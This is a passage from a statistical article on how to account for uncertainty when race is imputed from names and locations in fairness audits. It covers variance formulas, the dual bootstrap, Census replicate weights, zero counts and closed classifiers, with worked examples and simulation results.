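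Using American health records, Lu and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict race from the names and locations of 80,000 patients. They then estimated how common asthma, obesity and diabetes were in each group among 20,000 other patients. Allowing for imputation uncertainty hardly changed the intervals around these estimates for White, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but it made them much wider, in some cases twice as wide, for American Indian and Alaska Native, multiracial and "other" patients. When the researchers trained the model on equal numbers of patients from each group, the difference almost vanished.

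Flexible models can also add variance, because the auditor must estimate more coefficients from the same labelled records. If a simple logistic model is already correct, adding coefficients can raise G S G' but cannot lower it. The increase is greatest when the output varies strongly with the added proxies. But a model that is too simple gives wrong probabilities, which no variance formula corrects.

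The imputation term can also be zero. Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, show that if G = 0, the final estimate has the same variance as if the first-stage values were known. This usually happens when wrong first-stage values would still lead to the right final answer. For example, if the lender approved 65% of applicants in both neighbourhoods, the weighted disparity would be zero whatever shares the auditor used. An ordinary test for "no disparity" therefore gives no extra false alarms when the output is unrelated to the proxies, but it becomes unreliable when the output varies with them, as it does in most lending.

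### When both stages use the same people

With independent samples, the imputation term cannot reduce the variance, because G S G' is never negative. If the same people supply both the race labels and the outputs, the errors from the two stages can be correlated, and the formula gains a covariance term. That term may be negative, so the ordinary standard error can be too large.

This happens in medical and economic studies that weight people by their estimated probability of receiving a treatment. If a sample happens to contain too many young people among the treated, probabilities estimated from that sample reflect the surplus, so weights based on them partly cancel it, which weights based on the true probabilities would not do. Lu and colleagues cite work by Reifeis and Hudgens showing that accounting for the first stage can reduce the variance in estimates of a treatment's effect on those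 who received it.

Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo found that ignoring error from the first-stage model can overstate or understate the variance. In one simulation, they estimated a treatment's effect while controlling for an estimated probability of treatment, and ignoring the first stage overstated the variance. In another, they estimated what the average outcome would be if an input were higher, using as a regressor the part of that input that a first-stage model could not predict. Ignoring the first stage there understated the variance, and the confidence intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time at every sample size. An auditor could face either problem if she knows the race of some applicants in her audit file and fits the imputation model to them.

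### Imputation models from machine learning

The variance formula relies on a straight-line approximation, which works only if the errors in the coefficients are small and the disparity changes smoothly with the coefficients. Lu and colleagues prove that the formula holds for logistic regression if the model is correct, the data are bounded and the average probability is not too close to 0 or 1, among other technical conditions. They expect the proof to extend to other models fitted by solving equations of this kind, but leave the question open for models that are not.

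The thresholded estimator breaks the smoothness condition even with a simple imputation model, because it can jump in a way that no slope G can describe. Suppose the auditor in the example sets her cut-off at 0.75. The true values of pi are 0.8 and 0.2, so she should classify everyone in Eastside as Black and everyone in Westside as White. But with 100 labelled people per neighbourhood, at least one estimated share falls on the wrong side of the cut-off in about a quarter of imputation samples, and she then has only one group or none.

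Machine-learning models cause a different difficulty. Many have no fixed list of coefficients, and they smooth or shrink their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which leaves a systematic error that can disappear more slowly than the standard error as the sample grows. Resampling does not automatically solve this. Lapenta (2019), in *A Bootstrap Specification Test for Semiparametric Models with Generated Regressors*, explains that bootstrap tests designed for observed regressors fail with generated ones because they do not reproduce the first-stage error.

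In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo add a correction to the equation that defines the final estimate, so that small errors in the first stage no longer affect the estimate much. The correction is the first-stage prediction error multiplied by a weight. If there is another regression between the first stage and the final estimate, they add a similar correction for that.

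Their method assumes a single dataset, but the idea carries over to the weighted estimator if the imputation and audit samples have the same mix of proxies. The corrected equation for the Black average is then

average of pi(Z) × (Y − M1) over the audit sample + average of c(Z) × (A − pi(Z)) over the imputation sample = 0

The weight c(Z) is the average of Y − M1 among people with proxies Z, which the auditor can estimate from the audit file.

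Suppose a machine-learning model puts the Black share of Eastside at 0.85 instead of 0.80. Out of 1,000 Eastside applicants, the auditor would count 850 × 0.52 = 442 approved Black applicants instead of 416. She would find that the model's predictions are 0.05 too high by checking them against labelled people she did not use to train it. Suppose she also uses an approval rate of 50% instead of 52% when she calculates the correction. She then subtracts 50 × 0.50 = 25 approvals, which leaves 417. The remaining error is the product of the two mistakes, 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1. Multiplying two small errors gives a much smaller one, so the final estimate can be accurate even if neither model is very precise.

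The correction needs people whom the model has not seen, because a flexible model can fit its own training data too closely and hide its errors. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo therefore use cross-fitting:

1. Split the data at random into several groups.
2. Set one group aside, and use the others to fit the first-stage model, any later regression and the correction weights.
3. Calculate the corrected equation for the people in the group set aside.
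4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then combine the results and solve for the final estimate.
5. Calculate the standard error from how much the corrected values vary between people.

The method is called automatic because it estimates the correction weights from the data by a penalised regression, so the researcher does not need to derive a formula for them. In the simulation with the estimated treatment probability, the corrections removed about 85% of the bias with 100 observations, and coverage was close to 95%. In the other simulation, coverage came close to 95% only with 500 or 1,000 observations. There, even with the right variance formula, an uncorrected estimator's coverage fell from 59.4% with 100 observations to 24.5% with 1,000, because its intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

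The theory still requires the first-stage model's typical error to shrink faster than one over the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data should at least halve it. For logistic models, the probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, which rules out surnames or neighbourhoods that belong to only one group. The auditor also needs individual records with true race to calculate A − pi(Z), and published census tables do not contain such records.

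## The dual bootstrap: resampling both datasets

An auditor can also account for error in the imputation model without using a variance formula. She repeats the whole audit many times on resampled data, refitting the model each time, and measures how much the estimated disparity varies. Lu and colleagues call this the dual bootstrap because it resamples both datasets.

### The algorithm

The auditor needs an imputation sample of n_T people, an audit sample of n_P people and a type of imputation model, such as logistic regression. She then takes these steps:

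1. Draw n_T people at random from the imputation sample, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Fit the imputation model afresh to the people drawn.
3. Draw n_P people from the audit sample in the same way.
4. Use the new model to give each of them a probability, and calculate the weighted disparity.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, say, 2,000 times.
6. Take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

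Steps 1 and 2 simulate drawing different labelled people for the imputation sample. With different people, the model would learn slightly different probabilities, which would change the estimated disparity. The single bootstrap skips these steps and uses the original probabilities in every draw, so its results vary only with the audit sample.

Take the lender that approves 52% of applicants in Eastside and 78% in Westside, whatever their race. The auditor has 2,000 applications and knows the race of 200 other people, 100 from each neighbourhood. Of these, 80 in Eastside and 20 in Westside are Black. Suppose one draw from the imputation sample puts the Black shares at 85% and 18%. The matching draw from the audit sample happens to contain 1,000 applicants from each neighbourhood, with 530 approvals in Eastside and 770 in Westside. The weighted averages are then

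Black: (0.85 × 530 + 0.18 × 770) / (850 + 180) = 57.2%

White: (0.15 × 530 + 0.82 × 770) / (150 + 820) = 73.3%

so this draw gives a disparity of −16.1 points. The single bootstrap would apply the original shares of 80% and 20% to the same approvals and get −14.4. Over thousands of draws, the dual bootstrap's results have a standard deviation of about 1.92 points and the single bootstrap's about 1.23. These are the standard errors that the variance formula gives with and without its imputation term.

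### A test on artificial data

Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, for whom they knew the true disparity. They gave each person a single proxy, Z, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The probability of belonging to the group was exp(Z) / (1 + exp(Z)). The output was a score that, among people with the same Z, had an average of 5Z and a standard deviation of 3. The true disparity was therefore about 4.1.

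They ran 500 repetitions for each of nine combinations of sample sizes. In each repetition, they drew an imputation sample and an audit sample, fitted a logistic regression, and built 95% intervals from 2,000 bootstrap draws. They then counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

| Imputation sample | Audit sample | Dual coverage | Single coverage | Dual width | Single width | Width by formula |
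|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91% | 81% | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 94% | 66% | 3.1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 94% | 54% | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 89% | 87% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 93% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 97% | 67% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 87% | 86% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 88% | 84% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
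| 5,000 | 5,000 | 94% | 83% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last column applies the variance formula to this design. V is about 31.5 and G S G' about 58. A 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 standard errors wide, so multiplying both figures by 3.92² gives

squared width ≈ 480 / n_P + 890 / n_T

The single bootstrap captures only the 480 / n_P term. With 100 labelled people and 5,000 audit records, its interval is therefore a tenth as wide as it should be, and its coverage was 54%, compared with 94% for the dual bootstrap. With 5,000 labelled people and 100 audit records, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit sample, and the two methods had almost the same coverage, at 86% and 87%.

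More data can make the single bootstrap less reliable. Its intervals contained the true value 81% of the time with 100 records in each sample, but only 67% of the time with 1,000 labelled people and 5,000 audit records.

The coverage figures warrant some caution because they do not match the widths. An interval 0.3 wide, where the correct width is 3.0, should contain the truth about 16% of the time, far less than the reported 54%. With 5,000 labelled people and 100 audit records, both intervals have the width the formula gives, so their coverage should be close to 95%. Chance over 500 repetitions typically moves a coverage figure by at most two percentage points. Lu and colleagues attribute the dual bootstrap's shortfalls to small samples, since its guarantees hold only as samples grow, but they do not discuss the mismatch with the widths. The widths are more reliable evidence because the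 formula reproduces all nine to within 0.1. If the widths are right, the single bootstrap's intervals contain the truth even less often than reported when labelled people are scarce.

The simulation also tested the weighted estimator under ideal conditions. Scores depended only on the proxy, so they were unrelated to group membership among people with the same Z, and proxy bias was zero by design. The logistic model had the right form, and both samples came from the same population. The results therefore show that the dual bootstrap can correct an interval's width, but not how it performs when the estimate is biased.

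The double bootstrap, a different method from the dual bootstrap, is meant to improve coverage in small samples. It resamples one dataset, then resamples each resample to estimate and correct the interval's coverage error. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that it improved coverage in linear models, where ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value 89% to 94% of the time, but lowered it in logistic regression, from 94% to 96% with the ordinary bootstrap to 90% to 93%.

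### What the proof assumes

Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the bootstrap results scatter around the estimate just as estimates from fresh data would scatter around the true disparity. The proof relies on the conditions already given for the weighted estimator and the variance formula: a correct logistic model, the same link between proxies and group in both populations, zero average covariance between group and output among people with the same proxies, data within fixed limits, and a group share that is not too close to 0 or 1. Their simulation uses normally distributed data, which have no fixed limits, but they think a weaker condition would probably be enough.

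The proof also doesn't match the method. It has only one sample size and treats proxies, group and output as facts about the same person. That describes a single dataset that includes everyone's race, which would make imputation unnecessary. The version of the paper in *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics for the 21st Century* (2026) still has this mismatch.

When one dataset supplies both stages, their errors can be correlated, which affects the variance. The correlation depends on a weighted average of the covariance between group and output among people with the same proxies, where the weights are functions of the proxies. The proof assumes only that the unweighted average is zero. If the lender favours White applicants in some neighbourhoods and Black applicants in others, the unweighted average can be zero while the weighted one is not. Errors from two independent samples are uncorrelated,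 and the dual bootstrap preserves this independence by resampling each dataset separately.

Economists face a similar linear problem when they study how earnings pass from parents to children, because they often lack a dataset with both generations' earnings. They can use one sample to predict parents' earnings from background variables and another to relate the same variables to children's earnings. Pacini and Windmeijer (2016), in *Robust inference for the Two-Sample 2SLS estimator*, derive the variance of the final estimate. They assume that the samples are independent, that the ratio of their sizes approaches a positive number as both grow, and that the first-stage coefficients are the same in both populations, although the mix of background variables may differ. Under these assumptions, the variance is the sum of one part from each sample.

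The same reasoning should work for the dual bootstrap, because the error in the disparity also splits into one part from each sample. Standard bootstrap theory covers each part, and drawing the resamples separately keeps the two parts independent. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (2025) builds a bootstrap proof from one-sample results in this way, for two samples of different sizes. Survey statisticians already resample two datasets separately. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023), for example, gives an algorithm that redraws two surveys, each at its own size, to estimate variances.

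An auditor can also put both samples in one file, where the labelled people contribute to the equation for the model's coefficients and the applicants contribute to the equations for the group averages. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that for records like these, which are independent but not identically distributed, the usual variance estimate can be too large unless each record's contribution averages zero at the true values. This condition holds here if the imputation model is correct and the average covariance is zero. *Generalized bootstrap for estimating equations* shows that bootstrap variance estimates also work for independent contributions, but only for a single parameter, and an audit has at least three.

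### The health-records application

In their study of asthma, obesity and diabetes, Lu and colleagues used the dual bootstrap with a random forest as the imputation model, a case the method's proof doesn't cover. All the patients had reported their own race, which the researchers hid in the audit sample. They converted names and locations into numbers, such as the share of people with a given surname who are Black. Then they fitted a forest of 100 trees, because earlier research had found random forests more accurate than BISG on these records. They refitted the forest in each of the dual bootstrap's 100 draws.

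For rare groups, the dual bootstrap's intervals are up to about twice as wide as the single bootstrap's, so the choice of method can matter a lot. But the researchers report only widths, so the study does not show whether either method's intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

The interval widths are also imprecise with so few draws. If the results follow a bell curve, an interval with endpoints taken from 100 draws is typically about 10% too wide or too narrow, compared with about 2% for 2,000 draws. An error of that size cannot explain a doubling, but it could easily hide a small difference for the larger groups.

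### Where resampling can fail

Resampling imitates fresh data well when a small change in the sample leads to a small change in the estimate. Logistic regression meets this condition, but a decision tree does not, because a few different records can move the cut-points where it splits people. Averaging many trees smooths out much of this. However, the proof that the dual bootstrap is valid requires a model that solves a fixed set of smooth equations, which a forest does not, so it is an open question whether the method is valid for forests.

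Forests also cause a practical problem because each draw contains duplicates. If the auditor tunes the forest in each draw by fitting it to some of the people and checking it on the rest, copies of the same person can appear in both groups, which favours settings that memorise individuals. The auditor can avoid this by keeping all copies of a person in the same group.

The standard bootstrap is known to fail for some other models, including the lasso, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets small ones to exactly zero. *Inference for Two-Stage Extremum Estimators* (Houndetoungan and Maoude, 2024) cites research showing this failure when the first stage selects variables in this way. A weak proxy may drop out in one sample and stay in the next, and how often it drops out can differ between resamples and fresh samples, even when the samples are very large.

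Hard cut-offs create similar jumps in the second stage. With a cut-off of 0.75, the estimated Black share of Eastside (truly 80%) would be at or below the cut-off in about 13% of new samples of 100 residents. But the auditor resamples the 100 people she already has. If 84 of them are Black, fewer than 2% of her draws will be at or below the cut-off. If 76 are Black, about 45% will. Both samples are one standard error from the truth, yet they lead to very different intervals.

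Doko Tchatoka and Wang (2025) prove a failure of this kind in another two-stage problem, where a yes-or-no test decides which estimator the researcher uses. The standard wild bootstrap, which keeps the explanatory variables and randomly alters the regression errors, is invalid there. The dual bootstrap may still work for some thresholded audits. If applicants have thousands of different surnames and addresses, only a few are close to the cut-off at any time, and their jumps partly average out. The risk of failure is greatest when large groups of people share the same probability.

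An auditor could also use matching, which skips the model and gives each applicant the race of the labelled person with the most similar name and address. According to *Combining multiple observational data sources to estimate causal effects* (2018), Abadie and Imbens showed in 2008 that resampling the original records gives the wrong variance for matching estimators, because these estimators are not smooth. In each draw, roughly a third of the labelled people disappear and others appear several times, which changes how often each serves as a match. To fix this, the auditor can calculate each person's contribution to the estimate once and resample the contributions.

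### Clustered records

Drawing people one at a time treats each record as independent. Suppose the 100 labelled people in Eastside come from 25 households of four, and everyone in a household is the same race. The auditor then has only 25 independent observations of race, and the standard error of the Black share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08 instead of 0.04. If the same is true in Westside, the correct standard error of the disparity rises from 1.92 to 3.2 points. A dual bootstrap that draws individuals would still give about 1.92, so the auditor should draw whole households.

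Surveys often select areas first and then people within them, sometimes with unequal probabilities. Simple draws with replacement do not reproduce this design. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (2025) cites a more general bootstrap by Beaumont and Emond and illustrates it with a two-stage survey. The auditor therefore needs to know how the survey organisation chose the people in her imputation sample.

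Records can also cluster in two ways at once. People with the same surname may resemble one another wherever they live, and so may neighbours with different surnames. For such data, Lu and colleagues suggest Owen's bootstrap, which resamples each dimension separately. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017) shows that no method, including the bootstrap, can estimate the distribution reliably across all possible strengths of clustering at once, although the bootstrap it proposes works for any fixed pattern.

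### People in both samples

If the auditor knows the race of some of her own applicants, those applicants may belong to both samples. Resampling the two datasets separately would then break the link between a person's race and their output, and leave out the covariance between the two stages. She should instead draw one sample of people in each bootstrap replicate and keep each person's data together. *Combining multiple observational data sources to estimate causal effects* does this for a large dataset in which a subsample has an extra variable. Anyone from the subsample who is drawn also enters the resampled subsample. The paper also gives a version that keeps the number of people drawn from the subsample the same in every replicate.

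For the weighted estimator, the covariance between the stages is zero if group and output are unrelated among people with the same proxies. Resampling the two datasets separately then gives the right variance in large samples, even though they overlap.

How the auditor chose the labelled people also matters. In two-phase sampling, she might pick 1,500 applicants from her file, taking more from neighbourhoods with few Black residents, and ask them their race. Because she picks without replacement and at different rates across neighbourhoods, the labelled people are not independent of one another or typical of the file. *Bootstrapping Two-phase Sampling* (2014) develops a bootstrap for such designs that reproduces the randomness of both phases.

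### Computing cost

The dual bootstrap fits the imputation model once per draw. With 2,000 draws, a logistic regression that fits in a tenth of a second takes a little over three minutes, but a forest that fits in a minute takes 33 hours on one machine. Lu and colleagues used a subset of their health records because of computing limits. The draws are independent, so an auditor can split them across several machines.

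If the audit sample is far larger than the imputation sample, it adds negligible variance, and the auditor can resample only the labelled people in the imputation sample. In the simulation with 100 labelled people and 5,000 audit records, this would give an interval about 2.98 wide instead of 3.00. She avoids redrawing a large audit file but still has to refit the model each time.

To avoid repeating the full two-stage calculation, the auditor can use the simulation method of Houndetoungan and Maoude. It draws first-stage estimates from their estimated distribution, which for a logistic regression is usually a normal distribution around the fitted coefficients, and combines them with a normal approximation for the second stage. The method also estimates any shift the first stage causes in the final estimate, and can correct for it. But it requires a first-stage distribution that she can simulate,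 and for a forest she might have to resample to get one.

If the samples are independent, the auditor can also run the two halves of the dual bootstrap separately. She refits the model on, say, 200 resampled imputation samples while leaving the audit sample alone, and then resamples the audit sample 2,000 times with the original model. Adding the two variances gives approximately the full variance, with a tenth of the refitting that 2,000 joint resamples would require. She can also compare the two variances to see whether more labelled people or more audit records would narrow the interval more.

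## Proxies whose training records cannot be resampled

The dual bootstrap redraws the people in the imputation sample, so the auditor needs their individual records. For BISG, the Census Bureau holds those records and keeps most of them confidential. An auditor who buys a name classifier from a vendor also lacks the individual records, and usually knows even less about its training data.

### What the Census Bureau publishes

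BISG combines a table of surnames with a table of areas. The surname table contains counts from the 2010 census, so the auditor can rebuild the records behind it. If it lists 1,000 people with a surname, 400 of them Black, she creates 1,000 records, marks 400 as Black and resamples from them. She can't do this for surnames shared by fewer than 100 people, which the Census Bureau groups together. Lu and colleagues treat this resampling as optional because a census covers everyone. Resampling makes more sense when the name table comes from a sample, such as the voter files of a few states.

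BISG's table of racial composition by area usually comes from the American Community Survey, which questions only a sample of residents. The U.S. Census Bureau weights each response to represent several people and adjusts the weights in ways that outsiders cannot reproduce. According to the bureau, it releases individual responses for about five percent of the US population. These are only about two-thirds of the records behind the published figures, and they place people only in large areas, whereas BISG often uses block groups, which typically have 600 to 3,000 residents.

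An auditor can avoid survey error by taking the racial make-up of areas from the full census, as *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) does to impute the race of registered voters. But the census happens only once a decade, and neighbourhoods change in between.

For the survey, the bureau also publishes 80 variance replicates of each figure. To make these, it recalculates the figure 80 times with slightly altered weights. The variance of the published estimate is then

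variance = (4/80) × [sum over the 80 replicates of (replicate − estimate)²]

The bureau's *Documentation for the 2010-2014 Variance Replicate Estimates Tables* gives the example of a county with an estimated 94,433 boys under 15. The squared differences add up to 5,446,546. Multiplying that sum by 4/80 gives a variance of 272,327, and its square root, the standard error, is 522 boys.

The 80 replicates vary too little to be used as bootstrap draws. In this example, they typically differ from the estimate by √(5,446,546 / 80) = 261 boys, which is half the standard error, so an interval taken directly from them would be about half as wide as it should be. The factor of 4 in the formula corrects for this.

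### Drawing new neighbourhoods

Lu and colleagues use the replicates to estimate how far each area's published racial make-up could be from the truth, and then draw new make-ups at random. Write m for the list of published racial shares in an area, and m_r for the same list in replicate r. The covariance matrix of the shares is

C = (4/80) × [sum over r of (m_r − m)(m_r − m)']

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each share. The other entries measure how errors in different shares move together. For example, a survey that happens to reach too many Black residents of an area probably reaches too few White ones.

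The auditor then repeats these steps, say, 2,000 times:

1. For every area in the audit sample, draw a new racial make-up from a normal distribution with centre m and covariance C.
2. If the surname table needs redrawing, resample it and recalculate how common each surname is within each race.
3. Draw n_P people from the audit sample with replacement.
4. Recalculate their BISG probabilities from the new figures, and then the weighted disparity.

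The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Suppose the bureau estimates that an area is 30% Black and 70% White, and an applicant's surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people. The odds that the applicant is Black are 0.3 × 2 to 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.46. If one draw puts the area at 36% Black, the applicant's probability rises to 0.53, and the probability for every other applicant from that area rises too.

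The procedure draws each area separately, so it loses any correlation between errors in different areas, which the replicates preserve. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey Variance Replicate Estimate Tables*, the replicates let users combine areas and still get an exact margin of error. The bureau's documentation describes a general method in which users calculate any quantity once with the published estimates and once with each set of replicates, then apply the 4/80 formula to the results.

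An auditor could use this recipe for the disparity itself. She would calculate the disparity 81 times on the same audit file, get the imputation variance from the formula, and add the sampling variance from a single bootstrap. The method would not require a normal distribution and would take only 81 runs of BISG, but zero counts would still need separate treatment.

### Zero counts and impossible draws

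In many block groups, the survey reaches no American Indian or Alaska Native residents, and the published estimate is zero. All 80 replicates are then zero, so the formula gives a variance of zero. The true count may still be above zero, because the survey samples only some residents.

The bureau therefore publishes a separate margin of error for zero counts, which it calculates from the average survey weight and the size of the area. Its documentation gives an example of three census tracts with margins of 11, 11 and 13 people. These are 90% margins, so a margin of 11 means a standard error of 11 / 1.645 = 6.7 people. Lu and colleagues replace the zeros in the replicates with random whole numbers from a range set to match the bureau's margin. They in effect assume that a zero-count group's error is unrelated to errors in the other groups' counts.

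A normal distribution centred on zero produces negative values half the time. The researchers set these to zero and describe this as necessary, but they don't discuss how it affects the average. With a standard error of 6.7 people, the resulting draws average 2.7 people instead of zero. The bootstrap therefore adds members of the group to areas where the published estimate has none.

They suggest that a Dirichlet distribution might avoid negative draws, because it produces only positive shares that add up to one. But it would probably fit less well. Once its averages match the published shares, it has only one number left to adjust, which usually isn't enough to reproduce a whole covariance matrix. A Dirichlet distribution also cannot give a positive share to a group whose average is zero.

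The two tables can also contradict each other. The surname table may show that only White people have an applicant's surname, while the survey shows no White residents in the applicant's block group. BISG then gives every race a probability of zero. This can happen in any BISG audit, but it happens more often in a bootstrap, which recalculates the probabilities many times. As a stopgap, Lu and colleagues ignore the address in such cases and use the surname alone.

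### How much the intervals change

To measure the effect on standard errors, the researchers ran 100 simulations of 1,000 people each, drawing surnames and block groups at their national frequencies. They drew everyone's output from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of name, address or race. In each simulation, they estimated each group's average output and its standard error.

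| Group | Single bootstrap | Dual bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hispanic | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Black | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Multiracial | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The dual bootstrap makes almost no difference for most groups. Lu and colleagues conclude that imputation uncertainty in BISG is generally negligible, probably because the model is rigid and is built from millions of records.

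However, the simulation would hide most of this uncertainty even if BISG were imprecise, because the output is unrelated to names or addresses. The imputation term in the variance formula is therefore zero in large samples, as it is for the lender who approves 65% of applicants in both neighbourhoods.

The errors were also unusually likely to cancel out, because the country has about 240,000 block groups, so nearly all of the 1,000 people lived in different ones, each with its own independent error. A lender with many applicants from a few areas cannot rely on this cancellation. In the two-neighbourhood example, if the survey's estimate of each Black share had a standard error of 4 percentage points, the imputation part of the disparity's standard error would be 1.47 points, the same as with 100 labelled people per neighbourhood.

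Elzayn and colleagues' study of US tax audits is better evidence that the uncertainty can be small, because its output did vary with imputed race. According to the chapter by Lu and colleagues in *Race, Ethnicity, and Economic Statistics for the 21st Century*, the study used over 100 million tax returns, and the dual bootstrap made the standard errors only slightly larger in absolute terms. But sampling error is tiny with so many returns, so even a slight increase could be a large share of the total standard error.

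### Why one standard error fell

The drop from 0.18 to 0.11 for American Indians and Alaska Natives comes from the zero-count areas rather than from a gain in precision. Members of this group are about 0.6% of the population and live close together, so most block groups in most states have an estimated count of zero. The single bootstrap gives people in those areas no weight in the group's average, while the dual bootstrap gives many of them a little.

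When the output has a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.18 corresponds to an average over about 31 people, and 0.11 to about 83. In the simulation, the extra people are as informative as real members of the group because everyone's output comes from the same bell curve.

In a real audit, outputs might differ between groups. Suppose a lender approves 40% of American Indian and Alaska Native applicants and 70% of everyone else. If a fifth of the weight in the bootstrap draws goes to people in zero-count areas, nearly all of whom belong to other groups, the draws of the American Indian and Alaska Native approval rate will centre on about 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in outputs could raise the standard error instead of lowering it.

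The 0.11 is also hard to defend as the standard error of the auditor's published estimate. That estimate gives people in zero-count areas no weight, while the dual bootstrap gives those areas small shares, so it measures the scatter of a different estimate. With independent samples, imputation uncertainty should add to the sampling variance, not reduce it. To be consistent, the auditor would have to use the same small shares in her published estimate.

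The researchers repeated the simulation state by state. In most states, the dual bootstrap left the standard error for White people unchanged, raised it for multiracial people and lowered it for American Indians and Alaska Natives. They then altered the data for New Mexico, where the survey estimates 181,021 American Indian and Alaska Native residents in total and none in about 49% of block groups. They varied the total from 50,000 to 400,000 and the share of block groups with none from 30% to 80%. The dual bootstrap lowered the group's standard error more when the group was smaller and concentrated in fewer block groups.

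### Starting from a prior

Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, also use a bootstrap to include uncertainty about race. According to Lu and colleagues, the method starts with a prior, a distribution assumed for the racial probabilities before seeing the data, then updates it with the census estimates and draws new probabilities from the resulting posterior. Derby and colleagues warn that the standard errors from ordinary regression software can give false confidence about the size and direction of a gap.

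When a survey finds no members of a group in an area, the estimate of the group's share depends on the prior. Suppose the survey reaches 100 residents and finds none. If the prior treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior mean is 1/102, or about 1%, and no draw is negative. If the prior instead favours shares near 0% and 100% (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1), the mean is about 0.1%. For a group that makes up 0.6% of the population, the choice between these priors could determine how much weight zero-count areas receive.

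The auditor would also have to decide how much evidence each published count represents. In the Census Bureau's examples, the average survey weight in Maryland and New Mexico is 13, so the count for an area of 1,300 people might be based on about 100 responses. Treating that count as 1,300 independent observations would make the posterior far too narrow.

Lu and colleagues reject a prior because they consider any choice of prior arbitrary. They prefer the Census Bureau's own estimate of the uncertainty, since the bureau knows how it chose its sample, who failed to respond and how it adjusted for both. They do see one advantage in a prior, which is that it lets analysts treat the population in any one year as a draw from a larger, imaginary population. The bureau's replicates cover only the error from surveying part of the real one.

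In their view, this matters only to someone interested in the imaginary population's racial probabilities for their own sake. A researcher studying tax audits in a given year needs to know how accurate the racial estimates are for that year. This seems right for most audits. A stronger practical reason to use a prior is that it avoids negative draws, although the auditor should then check whether the results for rare groups change with the prior.

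Neither method corrects bias. Derby and colleagues say so directly. Lu and colleagues assume that the probabilities are correct, though they judge that bias is probably the larger source of error in BISG. Their simulation cannot test that judgement, because it never assigns anyone a true race. *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, 2025) provides evidence for the judgement from tax records combined with data on race. BIFSG overstated the probability that non-White people were White, and so understated the differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers.

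### Closed classifiers

Some proxies come with no published tables or margins of error. Fisher and colleagues list a commercial product, Zest Race Predictor, among the alternatives to BISG. An auditor might also ask a language model to guess each applicant's gender from their first name. Both give her a label or a score for each person, but she cannot resample the training data or refit the model.

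For some methods, an auditor can resample only part of the training data. BISG normally assigns a generic probability to surnames missing from the census list. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces this with a probability derived from an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model produces for each name. An auditor who uses labelled names to fit the model that predicts race from embeddings can resample those names, but not the data used to train the embedding model.

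An auditor using a fully closed classifier can still resample the audit sample. If she has a test set of people whose true group she knows, she can resample that too. The simplest approach is to treat the classifier's output as a proxy, Z, and use the test set as the imputation sample. The ordinary dual bootstrap then applies.

Suppose a language model labels 200 people in a test set as women and 200 as men. Of those labelled women, 180 are women, and of those labelled men, 20 are. The imputed probability of being a woman is then 0.9 for anyone with the first label and 0.1 for anyone with the second, each with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. In an audit file with 1,000 people under each label, a lender approves 60% of those labelled women and 70% of those labelled men. The weighted disparity is −8 points. Sampling contributes 1.70 points to its standard error and the test set 0.30,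 for a total of 1.72. With 100 times as many applicants, the sampling contribution falls to 0.17 points, which is less than the test set's 0.30.

This works only if the link between labels and true gender is the same in the test set as among the applicants. If a smaller share of applicants are women, for instance, fewer of those labelled women will be women, even if the classifier is equally accurate for each gender. A vendor's own test set may also overlap with its training data and make the classifier look better than it is. (An auditor can also use a test set to measure how often the classifier mislabels each group, and reproduce those errors in a bootstrap.)

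Without a test set, it is less clear whether the classifier has any imputation uncertainty. If the auditor repeated her audit on new applicants with the same classifier, each name would get the same score, so the classifier's errors would cause the same bias every time and add no variance. If a vendor's model puts Eastside's Black share at 85% instead of the true 80%, and gets Westside right, the weighted disparity becomes −16.9 points instead of −15.6. With 200,000 applicants, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about −17.2 to −16.7 and misses the true disparity in almost every audit.

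The vendor could treat the same error as variance. If it could retrain the model on new people, the estimated share might come out at 77% or 82%, and that scatter would be imputation uncertainty. Whether the error counts as variance or bias depends on whether the auditor imagines repeating the model's training or only the audit. She still needs to allow for the error if she wants an interval for the true disparity, but she can't estimate its size by resampling the audit file.

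In the health-records study by Lu and colleagues, for instance, a customer who received only the random forest's scores could not have refitted the forest and would have had to publish the single bootstrap's narrower intervals for rare groups.

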